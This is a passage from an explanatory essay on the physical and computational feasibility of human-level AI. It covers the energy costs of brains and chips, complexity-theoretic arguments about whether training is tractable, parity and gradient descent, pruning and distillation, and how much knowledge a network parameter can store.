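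No two such circuits would be exactly alike, so each would have to learn weights suited to its own quirks. Those weights would be useless in another device, and the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and he thinks it may be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts.

Hinton himself offered a counterargument in lectures in 2023, when he argued that being able to run exact copies of a network may be worth the extra electricity that digital hardware uses. Thousands of identical digital copies can learn from different data and then combine what they have learned by sharing changes to their weights. People and mortal computers can pass on what they learn only through examples and words, which is much slower. His proposal for mortal computers is therefore a reason to expect digital intelligence to use more power than a brain,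 but not to expect it to be less capable.

### What it costs to compute a number and to move one

The minimum heat from erasing a bit, known as Landauer's limit, exists because erasure reduces two possible states to one, and the disorder that the bit loses has to reappear in its surroundings. Actual devices are far above this limit:

| Event | Approximate energy (joules) |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at body temperature, at Landauer's limit | 3 × 10⁻²¹ |
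| One 16-bit operation on an Nvidia B200 GPU at full speed | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Fetching one 16-bit weight from the memory beside the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One spike arriving at one synapse | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

The energy per operation is the B200's power, 1,000 watts, divided by its peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The energy per weight is based on an assumed 4 picojoules (4 × 10⁻¹² joules) or so per bit, which is typical of this kind of memory. The energy per spike arriving at a synapse is the brain's 20 watts divided by 10¹⁴ such spikes a second, and this estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

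By these estimates, a spike uses about half as much energy as a digital operation, though it may be equivalent to anywhere from one to 100 of them. The gap is larger for memory, because fetching a weight takes about 70 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition that use it. A synapse stores its own strength and applies it to the signal on the spot, so the brain doesn't need this fetch.

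Sending a signal further takes more energy because the signal has to charge the whole length of the wire. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, the computer scientist John Hennessy gives figures for an older generation of chips. A 16-bit multiplication took 1.1 picojoules. Reading from the nearest small memory took 10 picojoules, from a larger one further away 100, and from separate memory chips 1,300 to 2,600.

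Cannell works out the consequence for a brain-sized network in *Brain Efficiency* (2022). Wires on a chip use about 10⁻¹³ joules to carry a bit one millimetre, and a GPU's main memory is about 3 centimetres away. Reading 10¹⁵ bits of weights once would therefore take

10¹⁵ × 30 × 10⁻¹³ = 3,000 joules.

Reading every weight 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. Reading each weight only when a spike arrives, about once a second, would take 3 kilowatts, still 150 times the power the brain uses.

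Operators reduce this overhead by using each weight many times after fetching it. A B200 chip can do about 280 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A language model with 16-bit weights needs about one operation per byte to produce the next token of a single conversation, so serving one user would leave the chip's arithmetic units idle more than 99% of the time. Serving hundreds of users at once shares each fetch among them.

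Cannell estimates that it would take about 1,000 GPUs of 2021 to hold a brain-sized network, and that they could run 1,000 copies of it at once. If each GPU used a kilowatt, including cooling, each copy would also use a kilowatt, or 50 times as much power as a brain. That would rule out running a copy inside a battery-powered robot. But at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each copy would cost about $900 a year, far less than a person's wages. The hardware would cost more than the electricity, and running even one copy would require all 1,000 GPUs, which would not be compact.

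### Is the brain close to the physical limits?

Cannell also argues that the brain's energy efficiency leaves little room for improvement. At Landauer's minimum energy, the random motion of molecules can flip a bit almost half the time, so reliable signals need about 50 times that energy. He estimates that signalling along the brain's wiring must take at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Multiplying two numbers to 8-bit precision with a noisy analogue device takes around 100,000 charged particles, and the brain's synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt for such multiplications. Since he puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, he concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit. By the same reasoning, GPUs are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their limit.

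This would also explain why brains are slow. Energy use rises in proportion to speed, so Cannell calculates that a device as efficient as the brain would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, challenges each part of the calculation. A bit may need a lot of energy to resist noise, but a well-designed device could recover most of that energy when erasing the bit. A machine also doesn't have to multiply with noisy analogue parts. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally requires erasing at most 16 bits, which at Landauer's limit takes about 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's analogue version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

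Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each signal into heat. Machines that recover this energy may never be practical at room temperature, and he agreed to write "conventional computation" in future. His argument now depends on what engineers know how to build, and superconducting wires or some new device could change that.

Other physicists doubt that the brain is near Landauer's limit. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) reports that Riedel considers it very unlikely, because nerves spend far more energy than their simple messages require. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, its output fibre. Even so, biology may have little room to improve that machinery.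 Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that axons may already be as thin as physics allows, because channels opening at random in a much thinner one would set off false spikes.

The brain can therefore use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum and still be hard to beat with existing wires and switches. These calculations don't show that thinking requires as many operations as the brain performs, and a machine that needed fewer could use less energy without better hardware.

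### Have the gains in chips run out?

A network that is impractical on today's chips might become practical on later ones, but the computer scientist Tim Dettmers thinks that little improvement is left (*Why AGI Will Not Happen*, 2025). Shrinking transistors improves arithmetic more than it improves memory. An engineer could design a chip to do 10¹⁹ operations a second, but could not supply data fast enough to keep it running at that speed.

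Dettmers claims that GPUs stopped improving in performance per cost in about 2018. He attributes later gains to features that engineers could add only once, such as circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and arithmetic with 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects that improvements in how data centres connect their chips will run out in 2026 or 2027. Since each further step in AI performance takes a multiple of the previous step's resources, he predicted that scaling could continue for only one or perhaps two more years. His definition of general intelligence includes physical work, so part of his pessimism is about robots rather than thinking.

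Dan Fu, who leads work on GPU software at Together AI, replied a week later. In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he estimates that chips reach only about 20% of their peak arithmetic rate in leading training runs, and often less than 10% when models answer users. He adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not show what clusters of more than 100,000 newer GPUs could do.

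Raising utilisation from 20% can give a fivefold gain at most, and that gain can't be repeated. The lower utilisation figure for answering users also partly supports Dettmers, because chips that produce text spend much of their time waiting for data. Better software can reduce the waiting, but the chips must still fetch the weights.

Nvidia's specifications allow a partial test of Dettmers's claim about GPUs. The V100 of 2017 already had 16-bit arithmetic and matrix circuits, so comparing later chips at 16 bits leaves out the gains from lower precision:

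| GPU | 16-bit operations per joule | Bytes read from memory per joule |
|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 0.4 trillion | 3 billion |
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 5 billion |
| B200 (2024) | 2.3 trillion | 8 billion |

Operations per joule rose more than fivefold, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPUs peaked in 2018. However, Dettmers was writing about cost, and Nvidia does not publish prices. Bytes per joule rose less than threefold, so he is right that memory is falling behind computation. In January 2026 Nvidia announced its Rubin GPU, which reads its memory 2.8 times as fast as the B200 but also draws more power. Two years have not passed since his forecast, but memory was still getting faster in 2026, and AI models were still improving.

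Giving up flexibility allows larger gains. Wright and colleagues describe the HC1, a chip from the startup Taalas that has the weights of one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits. It reportedly runs about ten times faster than GPUs running the same model and uses about a tenth of the power. A proposed design that encodes weights in the routing of a chip's metal wires might be 1,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs, but that is a prediction. Both approaches still use energy to move the intermediate results that a transformer computes for each new text, and an owner who wants a better model has to buy another chip. Chirimuuta's premise 2 seems to hold for chips as well as brains, since tying a network to its hardware saves energy. But the HC1 is a digital silicon chip, so the saving does not require living cells.

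### Hardware modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic hardware borrows features of the nervous system, most often by putting memory next to the circuits that compute and by computing only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses in a box the size of a microwave oven, and uses up to 2,600 watts. About 800 of them would have 10¹⁴ synapses and use about 2 megawatts. Intel says Hala Point can run 20 times as fast as a brain, so a fairer figure for the same work is about 100 kilowatts, which is still 5,000 times what the brain uses.

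Silicon may be part of the reason. Most neuromorphic chips use conventional materials and copy only the brain's electrical signals. Artificial synapses made from organic molecules can run at low voltages but tend to be slow, variable and unstable. Programmable chips that multiply inside their memory, much as Hinton describes, are hard to scale up. Wright and colleagues report that the largest hold fewer than 10⁸ parameters, so a trillion-parameter network would need more than 10,000 of them.

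Their own proposal is to fix the network in a block of glass whose structure bends light in the required way. Each parameter would occupy a cube about one wavelength across. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a litre of glass could hold 10¹⁵ parameters, more than one for each synapse in a space about the size of a brain. Nobody has built such a device near that scale, and it would only run a network that people had already trained by other means.

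### How far have brain simulations got?

Brain emulation aims to reproduce what a particular brain does by simulating its parts. The largest simulations show how much computing this takes. In late 2024, a group at Fudan University reported a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 GPUs, roughly 65 to 120 times slower than real time. Its neurons were very simple, and the researchers inferred its connections from brain scans because nobody has mapped a human brain's wiring. Its activity resembled scans of a person at rest and during a visual task, but it could not hold a conversation or solve a problem.

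In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues reported a much more detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex, with 26 billion synapses and 9 million neurons, each divided into many compartments. Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, took about 32 seconds to compute one second of activity. The simulation produced patterns of activity but no behaviour.

Researchers do know the wiring of a much smaller brain, the fruit fly's. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of it with about 125,000 simple neurons that runs on a laptop. When they stimulated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems used the model to steer a simulated fly body that walked, groomed and fed. Ready-made controllers worked out the detailed leg movements, so the demonstration shows less about the brain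 model than the fly's lifelike movements might suggest.

Scaling up the mouse simulation gives a rough estimate of the hardware needed to emulate a human brain in similar detail. A human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has almost 4,000 times as many as the mouse model, and the simulation would have to run 32 times faster to keep up with real time. If the hardware needed grew in proportion to both, the emulation would take more than 120,000 Fugaku supercomputers. At 30 megawatts each, they would use about as much electricity as the world generates.

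### Copying a brain and matching its performance

That figure is for one way of imitating a brain, which computes the voltage in every compartment of every neuron thousands of times a second, whether or not those details affect what the person says. A program that only has to perform as well as a person may be able to leave out most of them, just as the emulators that only had to play Super Nintendo games needed far less computing power than the one that reproduced the console exactly.

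Such a shortcut is easier to find for a games console because its designers wrote down what it was supposed to do. No one has such a description of the brain, and Chirimuuta would say that no complete one exists that is simple enough to run. But a program can do a job that people do without a complete description of the brain.

On some tasks, digital hardware's energy use is already closer to the brain's than a comparison between data centres and brains suggests. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. That is 864 joules, which a brain uses in about 43 seconds. If a person would need ten minutes to write the answer, the digital system uses less energy than the writer's brain. The figure excludes the energy used in training and depends on many users sharing the same hardware. It also covers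 only requests that the model can handle, so it shows that digital hardware can do some of the brain's work with little energy, but not how much energy a system would need to do all of it.

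## Can training find a compact network, if one exists?

Even if some network matches human cognition and is small enough to run on hardware people can build, training still has to find its weights. A network with only a million one-bit weights has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so training has to reach a good one after trying a tiny fraction of them. This is easy for some kinds of data but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible for others, even when the data are perfect.

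### Finding the shortest program

No program can work out the length of the shortest description of every piece of data. If one could, a programmer could use it in a search program that goes through all strings of bits in order and prints the first one whose shortest description is more than a million bits long. The search program would need far fewer than a million bits, but it would itself be a description of that string, which is a contradiction.

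A time limit removes the difficulty, which comes from the halting problem. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a problem called MINKT, which is to decide, given a string, a time limit t and a length s, whether some program of at most s bits prints the string within t steps. A computer can always answer by running every program of up to s bits for t steps, but the number of programs doubles with each extra bit. Nobody has found a fast general method or proved that none exists.

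A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. *Partial Minimum Branching Program Size Problem is ETH-hard* (Glinskih and Riazanov, 2024) reports that Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding the smallest circuit for a partial function is NP-hard, if the proof may use random choices. A partial function is a table of inputs and outputs with some outputs left blank. The question remains open for complete tables. Learning is closer to the partial case, since a learner sees the right output for some inputs and has to fill in the rest. Hirahara also proved that learning small programs from examples is NP-hard.

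Even very small neural networks can be hard to fit. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) that there is probably no fast general way to decide whether a network of three simple threshold units can fit a given set of examples.

A small program that fits the data is worth finding because it will probably work on new cases. There are fewer than 2^(s+1) programs of at most s bits. If a program is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases, the probability that it nevertheless fits m random examples is less than (1 − ε)^m. The probability that any such bad program fits them all is therefore less than

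2^(s+1) × (1 − ε)^m.

With 70 million examples, this probability is negligible for programs of up to a million bits and an error rate of 1%. The data needed grows only in proportion to the program's length, so the hard part is finding the program. The calculation assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith deny that this is true of human life.

### The AI-by-Learning theorem

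Van Rooij and colleagues base their intractability proof on Hirahara's result. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and the ways people behave in them. They give her perfect data so that any remaining difficulty is a lower limit on the difficulty of the real project. She may write her program in any language that can express at least feedforward neural networks, logic circuits or something equivalent to finite automata.

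Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the revised version of the reply that contests the proof, sets out the formal problem. Dr Ingenia receives a whole number K and a way of sampling from D. She has to find a program A, at most K bits long, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

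Here s is a random situation, and n is the number of symbols needed to describe it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of acceptable ones in situation s. If 5 of 100 behaviours are acceptable, a random choice is acceptable 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin of ε(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If d is 2 and n is 1,000, a margin of one in a million is enough. The claim of intractability is therefore a strong one, because it applies even when training is allowed to fail most of the time and the program is allowed to be very poor.

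The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples (x, y), where y is a single bit, and a number k. One of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits gives the right y every time.
- No program of at most k bits is right more than half the time, apart from a margin that shrinks faster than 1/n^d for every d.

The solver has to decide which is true, and Hirahara's work implies that this is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast learner for Dr Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

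1. Treat each x as a situation and y as the only acceptable behaviour, so that chance is ½, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learner and test the program it returns on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this often enough that a learner able to succeed almost certainly does so at least once.
4. If some program clearly beats ½, a perfect program exists. If none does, no small program beats chance.

If the margin were one percentage point, 100,000 fresh samples would be enough to tell 51% from 50%. A fast learner would therefore give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which very few computer scientists think possible. The argument depends only on the learner's output, so it also covers methods not yet invented.

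The proof does depend on the program being compact. If the learner could return a program much longer than k bits, that program might beat chance even when no k-bit program did, and the test would no longer distinguish the two cases. Van Rooij and colleagues mean their conclusion to cover large networks too, but in the proof the problem is hard because the learner must find a program close to the smallest size that would work.

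Cryptography gives a different reason to think that learners of any size will fail on some data. An encryption program can be short, yet its outputs look random to anyone without the key, and using a bigger network would not change that. Goldberg and colleagues note that learning arbitrary polynomial-size circuits is intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures hold, but that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions.

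### Does the theorem apply to human behaviour?

Guerzhoy's main objection is that D changes meaning during the argument. In the informal version, D describes how people behave. In the proof, the learner must handle samples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which may have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on those samples, and its failure would not matter to Dr Ingenia. If the learner must succeed for every D, the proof can work, but it shows only that some functions cannot be learned, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

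A class of problems can be hard in general and still contain many easy ones, so proving that the class is hard does not prove that any particular problem in it is hard. For example, the satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether each of a set of variables can be made "true" or "false" so that a list of conditions all hold. SAT is NP-hard in general. But if each condition involves at most two variables, as in "Ann comes or Bob stays away", the problem is 2-SAT, which a computer can solve in time proportional to the length of the list.

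Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work equally well if one replaced human-level AI with classifying the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning this task is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The theorem is about what happens as situations grow more complex, whereas ImageNet is a fixed, finite task. But the situations people deal with are also limited in complexity, so if this difference exempts ImageNet from the theorem, it weakens the theorem's application to people just as much.

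Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For example, chess players make legal moves. Photographs also have structure, with parts made of smaller parts. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image, train easily on photographs because their design suits that structure. Guerzhoy calls such a built-in preference an inductive bias. He concedes that nobody may ever find good inductive biases for human-level AI, but says no one has proved that finding them is mathematically impossible.

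Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as Perfect-vs-Chance. One candidate is following algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. They usually need pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out the steps or a secret key, the task may be impossible but also unnatural. A person who watched someone else encrypt messages with a secret random key couldn't predict the outputs either.

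In 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. In the preprint, they wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way, though they accepted in a footnote that such systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks. In the published version, they changed "possibly" to "realistically" and limited the claim to reliability across all domains. Van Rooij made a stronger claim to the press, saying that AI systems can never be trained well enough to reach human-level cognition, according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*.

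Neither version of the article answers Guerzhoy's objection, although his reply had been public since 2024 and the journal that printed the theorem accepted the reply in 2026. The article also claims that the sun will die before anyone trains a human-level system. The theorem doesn't support that timescale, because it covers how fast the work grows as situations become more complex, not how much work is needed at the level of complexity people face.

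Unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised solutions, no efficient method can find a near-smallest program for every source of data that has one. Engineers therefore cannot count on a training method that always finds the most compact network. They may still find one that works on human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, observes that many doubts about language models are doubts about whether training can find a suitable network. One example is Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the question is whether training on text would produce it.

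### A small network that gradient descent misses

Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small changes, only works if a partly right network performs better than a wrong one. Parity is the standard example of a rule for which this condition fails.

Suppose a network must learn to tell whether a string of 100 bits has an odd or even number of ones in a hidden subset of positions. If the subset is positions 3, 8 and 20, and the network has learned to use only 3 and 8, it gives the wrong answer whenever position 20 contains a 1. That happens in half of all strings, so learning two of the three positions leaves the network no more accurate than guessing.

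The mathematics is easier with answers of +1 and −1. Let χ_S(x) be +1 when the bits of x in subset S contain an even number of ones, and −1 otherwise. For any two different subsets, the average of χ_S(x)χ_T(x) over all strings is exactly zero. It follows that for any function g whose average square is at most 1,

Σ_S (E[g(x)χ_S(x)])² ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. The part of the gradient that depends on the hidden rule is an average of this kind, with g determined by the network's current state. For a typical rule it is therefore only about 10⁻¹⁵, and it takes about 10³⁰ random examples to see so small an average above the noise.

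| Quantity | Amount for a hidden rule on 100 bits |
|---|---|
| Length of the rule | 100 bits |
| Hidden units that a network needs to compute it | about 100 |
| Examples that almost always determine it | slightly more than 100 |
| Operations needed to find it by algebra | about a million |
| Examples needed to see it in an average gradient | about 10³⁰ |

A compact network exists, and the data are enough to identify it. Algebra finds it quickly by treating each example as an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0 and solving the equations together, but the usual training method does not find it. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah tested that training method in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017). With 30-bit inputs, their network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

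Gradient training can learn some such rules. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues trained ordinary networks on parities of only a few positions. The networks could find the right three positions out of 50, from 19,600 possible choices, although their accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The training time grew roughly with the number of possible choices, which is about 47 trillion for 20 positions out of 50. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *On the Universality of Deep Learning* (2020) that training one example at a time can learn even full parities, but they had to design the network so that its training carried out another algorithm.

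Parity becomes easy to learn if the training examples also show the running answer after each position, because the network then only has to learn how one bit changes it. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that a network trained this way can learn parity efficiently. This supports Guerzhoy's point about written working.

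People could not discover a hidden parity rule on 50 bits from examples either, so a network does not have to do so to match them. Parity still matters because the smallest adequate network may likewise be one that training cannot find. Nobody knows how much of human thinking resembles parity in this respect. For much of what people learn, though, partial knowledge is useful, since someone who knows half the words in a language understands more than someone who knows none.

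### Why a bigger network is easier to train

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir tested whether training finds a small network that is known to exist. They generated data with a network of k hidden units, then trained a new network of the same size on that data, so a perfect solution existed. For k between 6 and 20, they proved that there are also inferior solutions that no small change improves, and training often ended in one of them. This happened much less often when the new network had slightly more units than it needed.

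An overparameterised network has more parameters than it needs to fit its data. Extra units help partly because training can try more possibilities at once. Suppose a parity rule depends on three of 50 input bits, and each hidden unit starts with connections to five bits chosen at random. About one unit in 1,960 will be connected to all three relevant bits. A network with ten units has roughly a 0.5% chance of containing such a unit, while one with 10,000 units will contain about five on average. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), Benjamin Edelman and colleagues found that wider networks with such sparse starting connections learned parities from fewer examples, and they describe width as a form of parallel search.

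Once training has found the useful units, most of the others may be unnecessary. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested a version of this idea in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, which they first released in 2018. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and train it.
2. Remove a share of the weights that ended up closest to zero.
3. Return the remaining weights to their original starting values.
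4. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 2 to shrink it further.

One of Frankle and Carbin's networks had 266,200 weights and recognised handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. With 21.1% of the weights left, it learned faster than the full network and was slightly more accurate. With 3.6%, or fewer than 10,000 weights, it still did about as well as the original. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, the smaller network learned more slowly and was less accurate. They compared the successful combination of connections and starting values to a winning lottery ticket, and using a large network to buying many tickets.

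These networks were tiny by current standards, and the original procedure did not work reliably on larger ones. With Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, Frankle and Carbin found that it worked better if they reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2021), the same group compared ways to choose which weights to remove before training. All of them produced less accurate networks than removing weights after training. The large network did contain a small trainable one, but the reliable way to find it was to train the large one first.

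### Shrinking a trained network

Pruning, which means removing weights from a trained network, is now a routine way to make language models smaller. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) showed that at least half the weights of models with about 175 billion parameters could be removed with little loss of accuracy at predicting text. Removing half the weights saves somewhat less than half the memory, because the computer also has to record which weights remain. If each weight takes 16 bits and each position needs one extra bit to mark whether its weight was kept, the average falls from 16 bits to 9 per original weight.

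Distillation starts with a new, smaller network, called the student, and trains it to imitate the larger one, the teacher. For a language model, an ordinary example gives only the next token that actually appeared. The teacher gives a probability for every possible token. If p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to token v, training lowers

Σ_v p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)],

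which is zero only when they agree. After "She poured the", the text may continue with "tea", but the teacher also shows that "coffee" is likely and "piano" is not. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean demonstrated the benefit in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A large network made 67 errors on 10,000 handwritten digits, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it learned from the large one's probabilities. So a good setting of its weights had existed all along, and ordinary training had missed it.

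Engineers often combine pruning and distillation. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Saurav Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia pruned a model with 15 billion parameters to 8 billion and 4 billion, and used distillation to recover lost performance. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch.

Distillation can save computation overall if the teacher already exists or will train many students. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple compared distillation with ordinary training in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Under either condition, distillation gives a better student up to a certain amount of computation, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that point, ordinary training catches up. If a teacher has to be trained for a single student,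 it is generally better to use the computation to train the student directly. At least in these experiments, then, distillation could produce a good small model with less computation, but ordinary training could also produce one with enough data and computation.

Reasoning is a different case, where the alternative to distillation is often reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens the steps that led to correct answers. A small model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, much like a network trying to learn parity. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team reported in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* that distillation gave an 8-billion-parameter model better results than reinforcement learning, in about a tenth of the computing time. During distillation, the student model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's at each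 token.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a student model's performance could get worse as its teacher improved. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), by Yuetai Li and colleagues, found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from imitating strong models' long chains of thought. These models often learned more from shorter chains or smaller teachers, and a mixture of long and short chains worked better than long chains alone.

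Abhishek Panigrahi and colleagues used parity to study one reason for this in *Progressive Distillation Induces an Implicit Curriculum* (2024). A teacher that has mastered a parity rule gives nearly certain answers, which contain little more information than the correct labels. Halfway through training, the teacher gives answers that still depend slightly on the individual relevant bits, which helps the student identify those bits. Students that learned from a series of partly trained versions of the teacher needed fewer examples than students that learned only from the fully trained version. A student may therefore fail because its training data is unsuitable, even when it has enough parameters for the skill.

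### What evolution's search cost

Evolution shows that a search can find a compact design for a human-level learner, because it produced the instructions for growing a brain in a genome of at most 750 megabytes. It can have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes of that length, because there are about 10^(1.8 billion) of them, and *The Geologic History of Primary Productivity* (Crockford et al., 2023) estimates that at most about 10⁴⁰ cells have ever lived. Small changes must therefore often have brought small advantages that natural selection could build on.

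Valiant made this idea precise in *Evolvability* (2009), which treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning that depends only on how well each variant performs on average. He showed that evolution, restricted this way, cannot reach parity rules in a reasonable time. If his model is roughly right, whatever makes human brains intelligent is not hidden the way a parity rule is. That is encouraging for gradient training, which also depends on averages. However, an advantage large enough for evolution to select for may still be too small to detect in an affordable training run.

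The search was enormous. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates its cost by adding up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries. She assumes about 10²¹ animals alive at a time, most of them tiny, with an average of 10⁴ FLOP/s each. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

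Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so by Cotra's figure evolution used several hundred trillion times as much. That figure leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings, which could add a great deal. But evolution was also selecting for disease resistance, fertility and many other traits, and engineers who aim directly at intelligence may need far less compute.

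Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against claims of intractability. If no physical process can tractably produce organisms that use language, he argues, then either NP-hard problems are easy after all or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He thinks doubting that those problems are hard would be more reasonable than believing in such an event. But these are not the only two explanations, because even an intractable problem may be manageable at one particular size, and evolution had a billion years to succeed once.

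Evolution may also have produced human intelligence by luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it fails on almost every other. Its success on Earth is therefore weak evidence of how likely that success was. They consider the evolution of complex brains in separate lineages, such as octopuses and birds, better evidence that at least the earlier steps were not extremely lucky.

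A person's learning takes far less computation. At Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in its first 20 years, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4. But engineers have to find their own design, while every child starts with one that took a billion years to evolve.

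## What can small neural networks do, and what do they lack?

Researchers have already trained many small networks, so experiments can answer part of the question. To match a person, a network has to store much of what the person knows and reason with it. So far, small networks have done much better at reasoning than at storing facts.

### How much can a parameter store?

Nobody knows exactly how much information ordinary text contains, so researchers measure a network's storage by training it on invented data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up as many as 20 million people. They picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, so the details of one person contain

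log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits,

where the numbers are the lengths of the five lists. They turned the details into short biographies, trained networks on them, and calculated the fewest bits a network must have stored to recall the details as accurately as it did.

Networks of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. With a little more training, they could answer questions about the people described in their training text, so they had not just memorised sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at this rate a network with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

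The networks needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per parameter, and stored only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. When useless text filled seven-eighths of the training data, networks that saw each useful fact 100 times stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. Putting a marker before the useful passages, similar to the site name on a web page, raised that fraction to one-half.

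Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of tokens instead. These have no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. The amount stored is

H(x) − H(x | θ),

where H(x) is the number of bits needed to write down the data x, and H(x | θ) is the number needed by someone who also has the trained network θ. A token to which the network gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a well-memorised string takes almost none. Morris and colleagues gave each network more and more strings until the total stopped rising, which happened at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision held no data.

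The figure depends on what the network has to memorise. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same approach to random labels and finds only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

These rates allow a rough conversion of Zheng and Meister's lifetime estimate of 4 gigabytes, or 3.2 × 10¹⁰ bits, into parameters:

| What the networks memorised | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 4 gigabytes |
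|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 9 billion |
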